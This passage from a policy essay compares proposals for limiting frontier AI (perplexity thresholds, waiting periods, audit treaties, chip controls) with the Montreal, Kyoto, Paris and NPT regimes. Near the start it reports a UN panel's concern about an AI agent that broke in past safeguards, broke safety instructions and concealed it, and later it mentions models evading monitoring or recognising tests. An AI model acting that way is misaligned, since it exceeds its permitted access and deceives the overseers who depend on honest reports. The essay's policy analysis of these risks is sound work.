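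Both AI bodies have responded with shorter publications. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained that they were issuing the first update to the International AI Safety Report because an annual report could not keep up. The UN panel's brief came out two months after OpenAI's disclosure. Both publications appeared far faster than the climate panel's reports usually do.

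Working quickly leaves less time for checking. The panel wrote its preliminary report in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report expresses a broad consensus, and the panel does not expect any member to endorse every point. Briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, and the panel released its first brief as an "advance unedited version". Accepting less scrutiny in return for speed seems reasonable for a brief about one incident. It is riskier for claims about where AI is heading, because those are harder to check and governments may base much more on them.

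### Disagreement over what the evidence means

Quicker reports would still leave a dispute about how to interpret them. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) accept that the break-in happened but reject the panel's account of why. In their view, OpenAI's system did what its developers built it to do. They argue that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when agents have a fixed goal, the legitimate routes to it are blocked and the rules are weakly enforced. They also object to treating what agents write as evidence of intentions, since the text only reflects what is plausible given the training data and the context. They would rather hold companies liable for the harm than base policy on contested predictions of catastrophe. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) had complained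 in July that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI acknowledges the companies' part in the break-in. Its press release for the brief *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. The panel is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal it. An agent that conceals its actions is dangerous whether or not it has anything like a human intention, so much of the panel's concern still holds despite the critics' objection to reading minds into text. The critics have a stronger case on liability, which governments can use now without settling what the agents were "trying" to do. But the brief points out that liability is hard to apply when causes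 are unclear or the losses are too large for one company to cover.

Experts also differ widely on how likely a catastrophe is. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad was 5% on most versions of the question, but 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put it at 10% or more. As in the idealised race described earlier, whether slowing down is worthwhile depends on that chance, so researchers with such different estimates could reasonably disagree about it. The UN panel gives no estimate of its own and says no reliable one exists.

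Climate scientists once disagreed about basic matters too. In 1990 the IPCC could not say whether people had already caused detectable warming. In 1995 it found a "discernible human influence" on the climate, and in 2021 it called human influence on warming unequivocal. But climate scientists were studying the same planet throughout, with longer records and better instruments. Researchers who disagree about AI are often arguing about systems that don't exist yet, and results from today's models may not apply to future ones.

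Some of the dispute can still be tested. If poor security was the main cause of the break-in, better isolation and monitoring should prevent similar ones even as agents improve. If the panel's deeper worry is right, more capable agents will keep finding ways around well-built barriers and get better at hiding it. Outsiders could tell which is happening only if developers reported both the attempts their barriers stopped and those that got through.

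## Common limits or self-written pledges

Governments that agree a technology is dangerous must still decide who sets the limits. They negotiated legally binding numerical limits in the Montreal and Kyoto protocols, but under the Paris Agreement each government chooses its own target. AI developers' safety frameworks resemble the Paris system, but they lack the common unit and fixed timetable that let people compare climate pledges. In the second half of 2026, senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic proposed limits that would apply to every frontier developer.

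### How Montreal turned a 50% cut into a phase-out

The 1987 Montreal Protocol required rich countries to freeze their use of chlorofluorocarbons at the 1986 level, then cut it to 20% below that level from mid-1993 and 50% below from mid-1998. A country's use meant its production plus imports, minus exports. Each chemical counted in proportion to the damage it did to ozone, so a country could start with whichever was cheapest to replace. Developing countries with low use had ten extra years to comply. Halving use would have slowed the build-up of chlorine in the upper atmosphere but not stopped it.

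Governments can tighten the Montreal Protocol's cuts without negotiating a new treaty. For a chemical already on the list, they can adopt an "adjustment" at one of their regular meetings. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting. An adjustment binds every party six months after formal notice, including any that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties have always agreed on adjustments without a vote, but a government thinking of holding out knows it could be outvoted.

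The table shows how much rich countries could use under each version, as a share of their 1986 level.

| Year | 1987 text | After the 1990 adjustment | After the 1992 adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80% | 80% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 1999 | 50% | 15% | 0 |
| 2000 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The zero limits allowed exemptions for essential uses, such as asthma inhalers. A little over five years after signing, governments had replaced a 50% cut by 1999 with a near-total ban from 1996. They had not needed to agree on the final limit in 1987, when the evidence was weaker and industry had fewer substitutes.

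### Kyoto's binding targets

The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for countries' combined emissions of six greenhouse gases, measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. On average, industrialised countries had to bring their emissions in 2008–2012 about 5% below the 1990 level. The European Union had to cut its emissions by 8%, the United States by 7% and Japan by 6%. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and Australia could emit 8% more than in 1990.

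The countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met their targets, some by buying credits from others. Russia and its neighbours met theirs with little effort because their emissions had collapsed along with Soviet industry. Global emissions rose anyway, since the United States stayed out and fast-growing economies such as China and India had no targets.

Kyoto had nothing like Montreal's adjustment procedure. Governments agreed on a second round of targets in December 2012, to cover 2013 to 2020, but the targets could not take legal effect until three-quarters of the parties had ratified them. They took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period they covered.

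### Paris pledges and their results

The Paris Agreement requires each government to submit a target every five years and report on its progress. Each new target is supposed to be more ambitious than the last. Governments also assess their collective progress every five years. They have no legal duty to meet their targets, and the experts who review their reports cannot reject a target as too weak.

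The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes an annual emissions gap report, which compares the pledges with what is needed to meet the agreement's goal of staying well below 2°C and trying for 1.5°C. The October 2026 edition projects 2.6°C of warming this century if countries carry out their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026), and 2.8°C under current policies. UNEP's summary, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tonnes. Countries would have to cut that by 45% by 2035 to bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100 after a brief overshoot, but the new pledges would cut it by only 11–15%.

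Governments also submit their pledges late. Targets for 2035 were due in February 2025, but only 60 parties, with 63% of global emissions, had submitted them by the time UNEP published *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, according to Down To Earth's *New climate pledges fail to ‘move the needle’ on warming*. About two-thirds of countries have now done so. *Emissions Gap Report 2025* projected 2.3–2.5°C of warming under the pledges, slightly less than the year before, but found that the new targets accounted for little of the drop.

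The Paris Agreement has still probably done some good. In 2015, the world was heading for 3°C of warming or more. *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (Balkan Green Energy News, 2025) reports that UNEP thinks the agreement played a key part in lowering the projections. Solar and wind power have also grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts. It is hard to say how much of that growth would have happened without the agreement, because government targets and subsidies helped make both technologies cheap.

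### Safety frameworks as pledges

A developer writing a safety framework has even more freedom than a government writing a Paris pledge. It chooses which dangers to track, how to measure them, at what level to act and what action to take. It can also revise these choices at any time, and nothing requires the new version to be as strict as the old one.

In February 2026, Anthropic retreated from its unconditional promise about its own models. This is the clearest case of a developer weakening a commitment, but there were earlier changes. In May 2025, the company narrowed its standard for protecting model weights to exclude theft by "sophisticated insiders". Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

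In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to allow the company to relax its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Like Anthropic, OpenAI reasons that strict precautions at one company achieve less if the public already faces the same danger from another.

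Such a clause is sensible for one company, but if every company adopted it, a single careless release could loosen the rules across the industry, and each company could truthfully blame another. OpenAI's promise to announce the change helps, because rivals and governments would at least learn of it. But a company could invoke the clause without any outside body agreeing that its rival's safeguards were worse.

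### What review, a common unit and a timetable would add

UNEP can add up governments' climate pledges and calculate an emissions gap because governments report in tonnes. AI developers' safety frameworks have no common unit, so they can't be added up. If one developer promises to act when a model gives a novice "significant" help in making a pathogen, and another when it gives "meaningful" help, it is impossible to tell which promise is stricter, let alone whether the two together keep the risk acceptable. A common set of tests with the same scoring would at least show which developer tolerates more risk.

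Outsiders already review the frameworks. METR assesses parts of Anthropic's risk reports, and academics have graded the published frameworks against each other. But developers don't have to respond to the findings. A formal review could require each company to explain, by a fixed date, why its threshold is higher than its rivals' or why it rejected a reviewer's recommendation. Even without a veto, such a review would make it more embarrassing for a company to weaken its framework quietly.

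Anthropic and OpenAI both make some of their precautions depend on what other developers do, so each has a reason to wait. Under a shared timetable, all developers would revise their frameworks on the same day, and each could offer stricter terms on condition that the others did too. Five years between revisions would be far too long. In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (2026), the engineering professor Philippe Fauchet expects that any standard agreed today will need revisiting within a year or two, and even that looks slow for frontier models. A revision every six months, with a rule that companies must publish evidence for any weakening, would be more realistic.

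The Paris Agreement has expert review, a common unit and a timetable, yet countries' pledges still fall far short of its temperature goals. This suggests that the same tools would reveal how far AI developers' pledges fall short, but whether developers then closed the gap would depend on how much they would have to give up.

### A limit based on how well a model predicts text

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants common limits closer to those of the Montreal Protocol. In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) called for turning company frameworks into widely mandated safety bars that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

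On 22 November, he suggested a unit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers calculate it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. They show the model new text and record the probability *p* it gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. For *N* tokens, the average loss is

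L = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

and perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. Lower is better for both. OpenAI published *L*, the logarithm of perplexity. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the company's latest models score below 0.8, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. If the company used natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%, and the newest models over 45%.

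Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when scores reach about 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 50%. He doesn't know what those capabilities will be, and he expects current ways of checking a model's alignment to become less reliable at the same time. He proposes that developers promise not to cross common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes as it works. He doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

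One problem with the measure is that companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 104. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens, it scores 0.80. If the other splits it into 160, it scores 0.65 and would already be past Pachocki's window. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would easily fix this, and OpenAI staff quickly said such adjustments were possible.

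Perplexity leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, and this problem is harder to fix. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for tasks such as solving problems and writing code. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of the progress in between. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so perplexity may be more informative now.

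Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but listed three drawbacks. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, gives the details:

- The limit could stop the wrong model. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149 on Anthropic's internal index of capability.
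- Developers could cheat at almost no cost, by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable.
- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would track three more things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are more directly related to the dangers than loss is, but they are harder to measure, and a model that recognises a test could hide some of them.

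AI has no unit as good as a tonne of carbon, but the climate unit is cruder than it looks. A tonne of methane has the warming effect of about 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century, or about 80 over 20 years, and governments chose to use the century figure. A more serious difference is that developers could train models to do well on whatever measure is used, whereas methane doesn't become harder to detect once someone starts counting it. Loss is therefore a reasonable early warning but shouldn't be the only basis for a limit.

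### A waiting period or a conditional treaty

Amodei's outline for US legislation has five parts: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and broader powers to control the pace of frontier AI development. The speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block training runs it considered too risky.

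To estimate how much the wait might slow progress, suppose a company produces a much stronger model every 120 days and does no work on its successor while it waits. A 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 180 days and slow progress to 67% of its previous speed. A 90-day wait would lengthen it to 210 days and slow progress to 57%. If the company produced a new model only once a year, the figures would be 86% and 80%. The real slowdown would be smaller, because staff and older models could keep working. Even a slowdown to 57% would only roughly cancel the 1.97-fold speed-up that METR calculated from Anthropic's figures.

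A fixed wait is attractive because nobody has to agree on what counts as safe. But it ends on schedule regardless of the test results, so the government's power to block training would matter most when those results were alarming. Someone would also have to define "much stronger", so the problem of measurement would remain.

Scholefield and colleagues recommend an international treaty that would require audits of any developer planning to train a model above an agreed amount of compute. The audits would cover the model, the company's information security and its internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. The treaty is conditional because development may continue as long as the auditors are satisfied.

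Earlier proposals for such a threshold ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. The lowest is far below the roughly 3 × 10²³ operations OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Researchers have suggested revising the threshold every year or even every couple of months as training becomes more efficient. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, sometimes far fewer. A treaty with its threshold at 10²⁶, the figure in California's law, would not have covered most of the Claude models released that year.

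The auditors would also have to decide what their tests must show. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that today's tests cannot certify a system as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti suggests starting with tests that would convince policymakers of a danger, such as a controlled trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a bioweapon. Others would require developers to prove safety. This choice matters more than the exact threshold, because inconclusive tests would allow development to continue under Righetti's approach but not under the other.

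| Proposal | What is measured | What triggers the limit | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki | Pretraining loss and other measures | A model about to cross an agreed score, not yet chosen | A concrete advance in understanding and monitoring AI |
| Amodei's speed limit | Whether a new model is much stronger | Plans to use it to build the next model | Perhaps 60 to 90 days passing |
| Conditional treaty | Training compute, then audit results | Compute above the threshold brings audits, unacceptable risk brings a pause | Auditors accepting the risk |

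All three would still let companies improve their methods while a limit held. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that capping models is therefore a bad way to slow AI, because research would pile up and a thief could use all of it at once. He prefers caps on the compute companies use for research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) works out this approach. The Montreal Protocol didn't have this problem, because better methods for making chlorofluorocarbons were worthless once nobody could sell them.

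### Whether competition law allows it

Competing companies that agree to slow development may be breaking the law. The US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbid agreements that restrain competition, and that can include competition to develop better technology. In 1969, American carmakers settled a lawsuit in which the government accused them of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

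Good intentions may not protect a safety pact between AI developers from antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, holding that companies can't defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. A pact to stop at a certain level of AI capability because racing is unsafe seems to rest on a similar argument.

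Some kinds of cooperation carry less legal risk. A company can adopt a limit on its own, and US law generally protects companies that jointly lobby for legislation. Courts often accept common safety standards if they have clear benefits and don't shut out rivals. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as one that labs could adopt "individually", which would be safer than a contract. But if each company's promise depended on the others making the same promise, a court might still treat the promises as an agreement.

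The Montreal Protocol avoided conflict with competition law because governments set the limits and chemical companies competed within them. Congress could do the same for AI, or exempt specific safety agreements from competition law. Competition law is therefore a strong objection only to a private pact, and it gives companies that sincerely want common limits a good reason to ask for legislation.

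### Leading firms and lost benefits

Critics suspect that the leading developers want limits to protect their own position, as David Sacks suggested in September. How far a limit would protect them depends on its design. Google can afford expensive audits more easily than a start-up can, and a threshold based on past performance would reward those already ahead, as the Montreal Protocol's 1986 baseline rewarded countries that had used the most chlorofluorocarbons. A single ceiling on capability would mostly help rivals, who could catch up while the leaders waited.

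The leading companies might still gain if the limit were set just above what they had already built in private. Anthropic's newly published figures include three unreleased models from August, September and November, and 机器之心 reports that the November model is significantly more capable than Fable 5.2. A company could use such a model to improve its other products while the limit kept competitors from building their own. A fair agreement would have to cover models that companies use internally, and developers would have to disclose them before anyone set the limit.

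Any limit that holds back dangerous models will also delay useful ones. Amodei gives AI's benefits for medicine as one reason to reject a general pause. Pachocki considers defence the strongest argument for continuing quickly, because AI is becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems and defenders have only a short time to secure them. Under any of the three proposals, people could keep using existing models and would lose only the additional benefits of the next ones. A delay of 60 to 90 days is short compared with the years that clinical trials of a new drug take, but it could seriously harm a hospital whose attackers have a better model than it does.

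One option, based on the Montreal Protocol's exemptions for inhalers, is to let approved defenders use a stronger model before anyone else. This works if the limit applies to using or releasing a model. It works much less well if the limit applies to training, because the developer would first have to build a dangerous model, since one that can find the flaws in a hospital's network can also exploit them.

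## What persuades countries and companies to join

Governments joined the nuclear and ozone treaties partly for what they got in return, such as reactors, money or extra time, and partly because staying out would have meant losing trade or allies. AI agreements so far carry very few such rewards or penalties. The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips, which almost every country wants. But it uses that control to hold China back, and it has not offered Chinese developers any safety conditions they could meet in order to buy the chips.

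### The NPT bargain

Under the NPT, a state counts as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which limits the group to the five recognised powers. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and agrees to accept IAEA safeguards. In return, it is entitled to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five powers promise to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and disarming.

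Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), inspectors check on the countries without nuclear weapons, but the nuclear-armed countries' promise to disarm has no timetable and no inspectors. Argentina called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*. When the Cold War ended, two decades after the NPT took effect, the United States and the Soviet Union still had about 57,000 nuclear weapons between them. The other parties had some leverage because the treaty was due to expire after 25 years unless they extended it, but they gave that up in 1995 by making it permanent.

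Most states joined nuclear agreements mainly to get access to peaceful technology. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, says in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* that most states are "in it for the carrots". They go to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for help with everything from radiotherapy to building power stations.

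### Allies and pressure

Much of what kept countries from building nuclear weapons lay outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Robichaud describes how the United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that gave up nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within its own bloc. The United States also put blunt pressure on South Korea and Taiwan, which had both already ratified the NPT. In the mid-1970s, it threatened its alliance with South Korea to make Seoul cancel the purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. In 1988, it made Taiwan shut down a reactor well suited to producing bomb material.

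In early 1963, Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told President Kennedy that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons within ten years. Four of them, China, India, Israel and South Africa, eventually built a bomb, all while outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The other four, Australia, Japan, West Germany and Sweden, joined the treaty and never built one. This is only a rough test of the NPT's influence, because Australia, Japan and West Germany also had American protection. Sweden had no such ally, but it was already winding down its bomb programme before it signed.

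### What the treaty did by itself

No country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards, and only North Korea has withdrawn from the treaty, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Supporters cite this record in the treaty's favour. The treaty may work by giving governments information about each other, which makes cheating riskier and leaves countries less worried about what their neighbours are building.

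Statistical studies have not settled whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits the spread of nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes thirteen quantitative studies with varying results. A big obstacle is that countries choose whether to join. Imagine 100 countries, of which 80 have no interest in a bomb and all join. The other 20 are tempted, and half of them join. If half of the tempted countries in each group build a bomb, then 5 of the 90 members (about 6%) and 5 of the 10 non-members (50%) build one, even though the treaty has had no effect. Researchers can try to adjust for how much each country wanted a bomb, but that is hard to measure, and almost no countries remain outside the treaty for comparison.

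Robichaud thinks the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered more than security guarantees, export controls or threats. I would give the norm less weight, because South Korea and Taiwan had both formally accepted it and still pursued weapons.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped most by giving Washington, Moscow and the IAEA a common rule to enforce. An AI treaty would similarly need powerful governments willing to press their own allies and companies to follow it.

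### Money, time and trade bans

The Montreal Protocol offered poorer countries more help and set stronger penalties for countries that stayed out. It gave developing countries ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person each year. The delay did not persuade China and India, which both stayed out in 1987. They expected hundreds of millions of their people to buy refrigerators, and they saw no reason to pay more for replacement chemicals when rich countries had caused the damage.

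In 1990, governments agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund. Rich countries pay into the fund, which covers the extra costs of switching to safer chemicals, such as the cost of new equipment for a refrigerator factory. It also pays for training repair technicians and for government offices to run the phase-out. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million to follow if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund later agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to close their chlorofluorocarbon production. Rich countries had contributed more than $4 billion by the end of 2019, and they agreed on a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026.

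Donors and recipients have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the ozone fund, so neither group can control the money alone. The fund spent little for what it achieved, mainly because it pays only the difference in cost between an old process and a new one. An AI fund of that size could pay for testing centres and security staff in a country like Barbados. It would have little influence on China, where Alibaba's investment plan alone is about 55 times the ozone fund's latest three-year budget.

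From 1990, parties to the Montreal Protocol could not import the listed chemicals from countries outside it. By 1993 they had also banned exports to those countries and imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. Countries outside the protocol were exempt if they could show they were meeting its limits.

Such a ban puts more pressure on outsiders as more countries join. Suppose a country earns $10 million a year by exporting refrigerators, and switching chemicals would cost it $4 million a year. If the treaty's members buy 20% of its exports, the ban costs it only $2 million, so it stays out. Once they buy more than 40%, joining is cheaper, and every new member raises the cost for those still outside. The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until countries with at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so its ban was powerful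 from the start. South Korea, a big exporter of appliances, at first expanded its own production of the chemicals but joined in 1992.

Emmanuel Macron has proposed making companies accept the Paris Call's principles before they can sell AI in a country's market, which would use market access to persuade them to join. The EU already applies its AI Act to foreign developers that sell there. But the United States has not signed the Paris Call, and American developers could give up a few small markets without losing much revenue.

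### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont, the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons, resisted regulation for more than a decade. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that the chemicals were a health hazard. In 1980 it helped found an industry alliance to oppose further limits, and it soon cut back its search for substitutes. But in September 1986 it publicly supported a worldwide limit.

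In March 1988, DuPont still opposed deep cuts in chlorofluorocarbons. Its chief executive, Richard Heckert, told three US senators on 4 March that the science did not justify such cuts. On 15 March, an international panel of scientists reported that ozone had thinned over populated parts of the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would stop making chlorofluorocarbons altogether.

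The popular explanation that DuPont had found profitable substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons and wanted governments to ban the competition is partly right. The substitutes cost several times as much, so few customers would buy them while the old chemicals were legal, and a company with DuPont's research budget could expect to do well in the new market. Chlorofluorocarbons also brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue.

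Profit from substitutes doesn't explain the timing of DuPont's decisions very well. The company had no substitutes ready to sell on a large scale when it first supported a limit in 1986. Its products also hadn't changed during the three weeks in March 1988 when it reversed its position. New scientific evidence had emerged, which left it open to lawsuits and to being held to its 1975 promise. European producers such as Britain's ICI could make substitutes too, yet they resisted cuts for longer. One difference was that DuPont faced a serious threat of regulation at home, which would have bound it but not its foreign rivals. Profit helps explain why DuPont preferred a global limit to an American one, but the science and the threat of regulation seem to have determined when it acted.

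The AI developers now calling for common limits are closer to DuPont's position in 1986 than to its position in 1988. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic support a limit in principle but have not agreed on a number. Their companies have more to lose than DuPont did, since they earn nearly all their revenue from AI models, although a limit on the next model would still let them sell the current one. If DuPont is any guide, they will accept a costly limit more readily when new evidence makes the danger hard to deny and when the alternative is a law that does not bind their rivals.

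### From nuclear suppliers to chip controls

India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries responded by listing the items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards. They also formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports and put them into national law.

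These controls did not stop the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan from building a smuggling network that supplied several countries' nuclear programmes. Robichaud still judges that the controls held up surprisingly well, because they made a bomb slower, riskier and more expensive to build. The United States and the Soviet Union both helped to found the group, so the two rivals enforced the same rules on everyone else.

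AI chips look even easier to control than nuclear dual-use goods. According to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), each of the dual-use goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. American policy on these chips has changed direction several times (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026; Epoch AI, *Diversion and resale*, 2026).

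| Date | What the United States did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted exports of advanced chips to China |
| October 2023 | Tightened and widened the restrictions |
| January 2025 | Announced worldwide licensing in tiers, with controls on some model weights |
| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China |
| May 2025 | Said it would not enforce the January rule |
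| July 2025 | Lifted the H20 restrictions, after which China limited imports itself |
| December 2025 | Allowed sales of the more powerful H200 to China |
| November 2026 | Restricted remote access and repealed most of the January 2025 rule |

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent banned chips legally as long as they were in another country and a non-Chinese company owned them. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says its new rule, in force since 19 November, is meant to stop companies from avoiding the export restrictions this way. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

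The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the risk of smuggling, but exempts many sales to American companies there.

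### How well the chip controls work

The controls have clearly reduced China's access to computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, reports that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said publicly that their access to compute is limited.

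The new rule could slow Chinese developers further. People familiar with Moonshot AI told The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026) that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Zhipu AI's next flagship model might slip into 2027. But that model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, so it is hard to tell how much of any delay comes from a shortage of chips.

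Smugglers also get many chips past the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. Its researchers added up the chips that had allegedly gone missing from legal supply chains, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. They also estimated how many dealers were selling banned chips inside China and how many chips each sold. The two methods gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. The combined range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

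Other evidence also suggests that China gets access to restricted chips through Southeast Asia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, traces restricted chips through Chinese universities and Southeast Asian middlemen. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. The Singaporean company Megaspeed, for example, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many to Chinese customers. Nvidia at first could not find about 50,000 of them but later said it had located substantially all. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

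Chip controls can still matter when some chips are smuggled past them. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they make up about 3% of the world's AI compute, and the top of its range is about 7%. Access to the models themselves may be a more serious problem. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that distillation could undercut the chip controls by letting Chinese developers draw on the abilities of American models. Zhipu AI also says that a new design lets its latest model match others three to four times its size.

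Some nuclear exports evaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group's controls, as some chips evade export controls now, but both superpowers supported the group. Selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, so the Chinese government, which is best placed to stop the trade, has no reason to do so.

### What an AI agreement could offer

Paul Scharre of CNAS told CyberScoop in 2023 that countries could get easier access to very capable models for peaceful uses if they accepted controls on chips, licences for data centres and monitoring of who trains powerful models. They could use a model for scientific discovery, for example, but not to make biological weapons.

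CyberScoop's article questions whether this reward is worth much. The IAEA helps countries build an industry that needs a lot of money and expertise, and AI may not have similar barriers. Robichaud saw no clear market failure that would keep AI's benefits from spreading without an agency. Scharre himself worried that a single person could leak a model and end the supplier's control over it.

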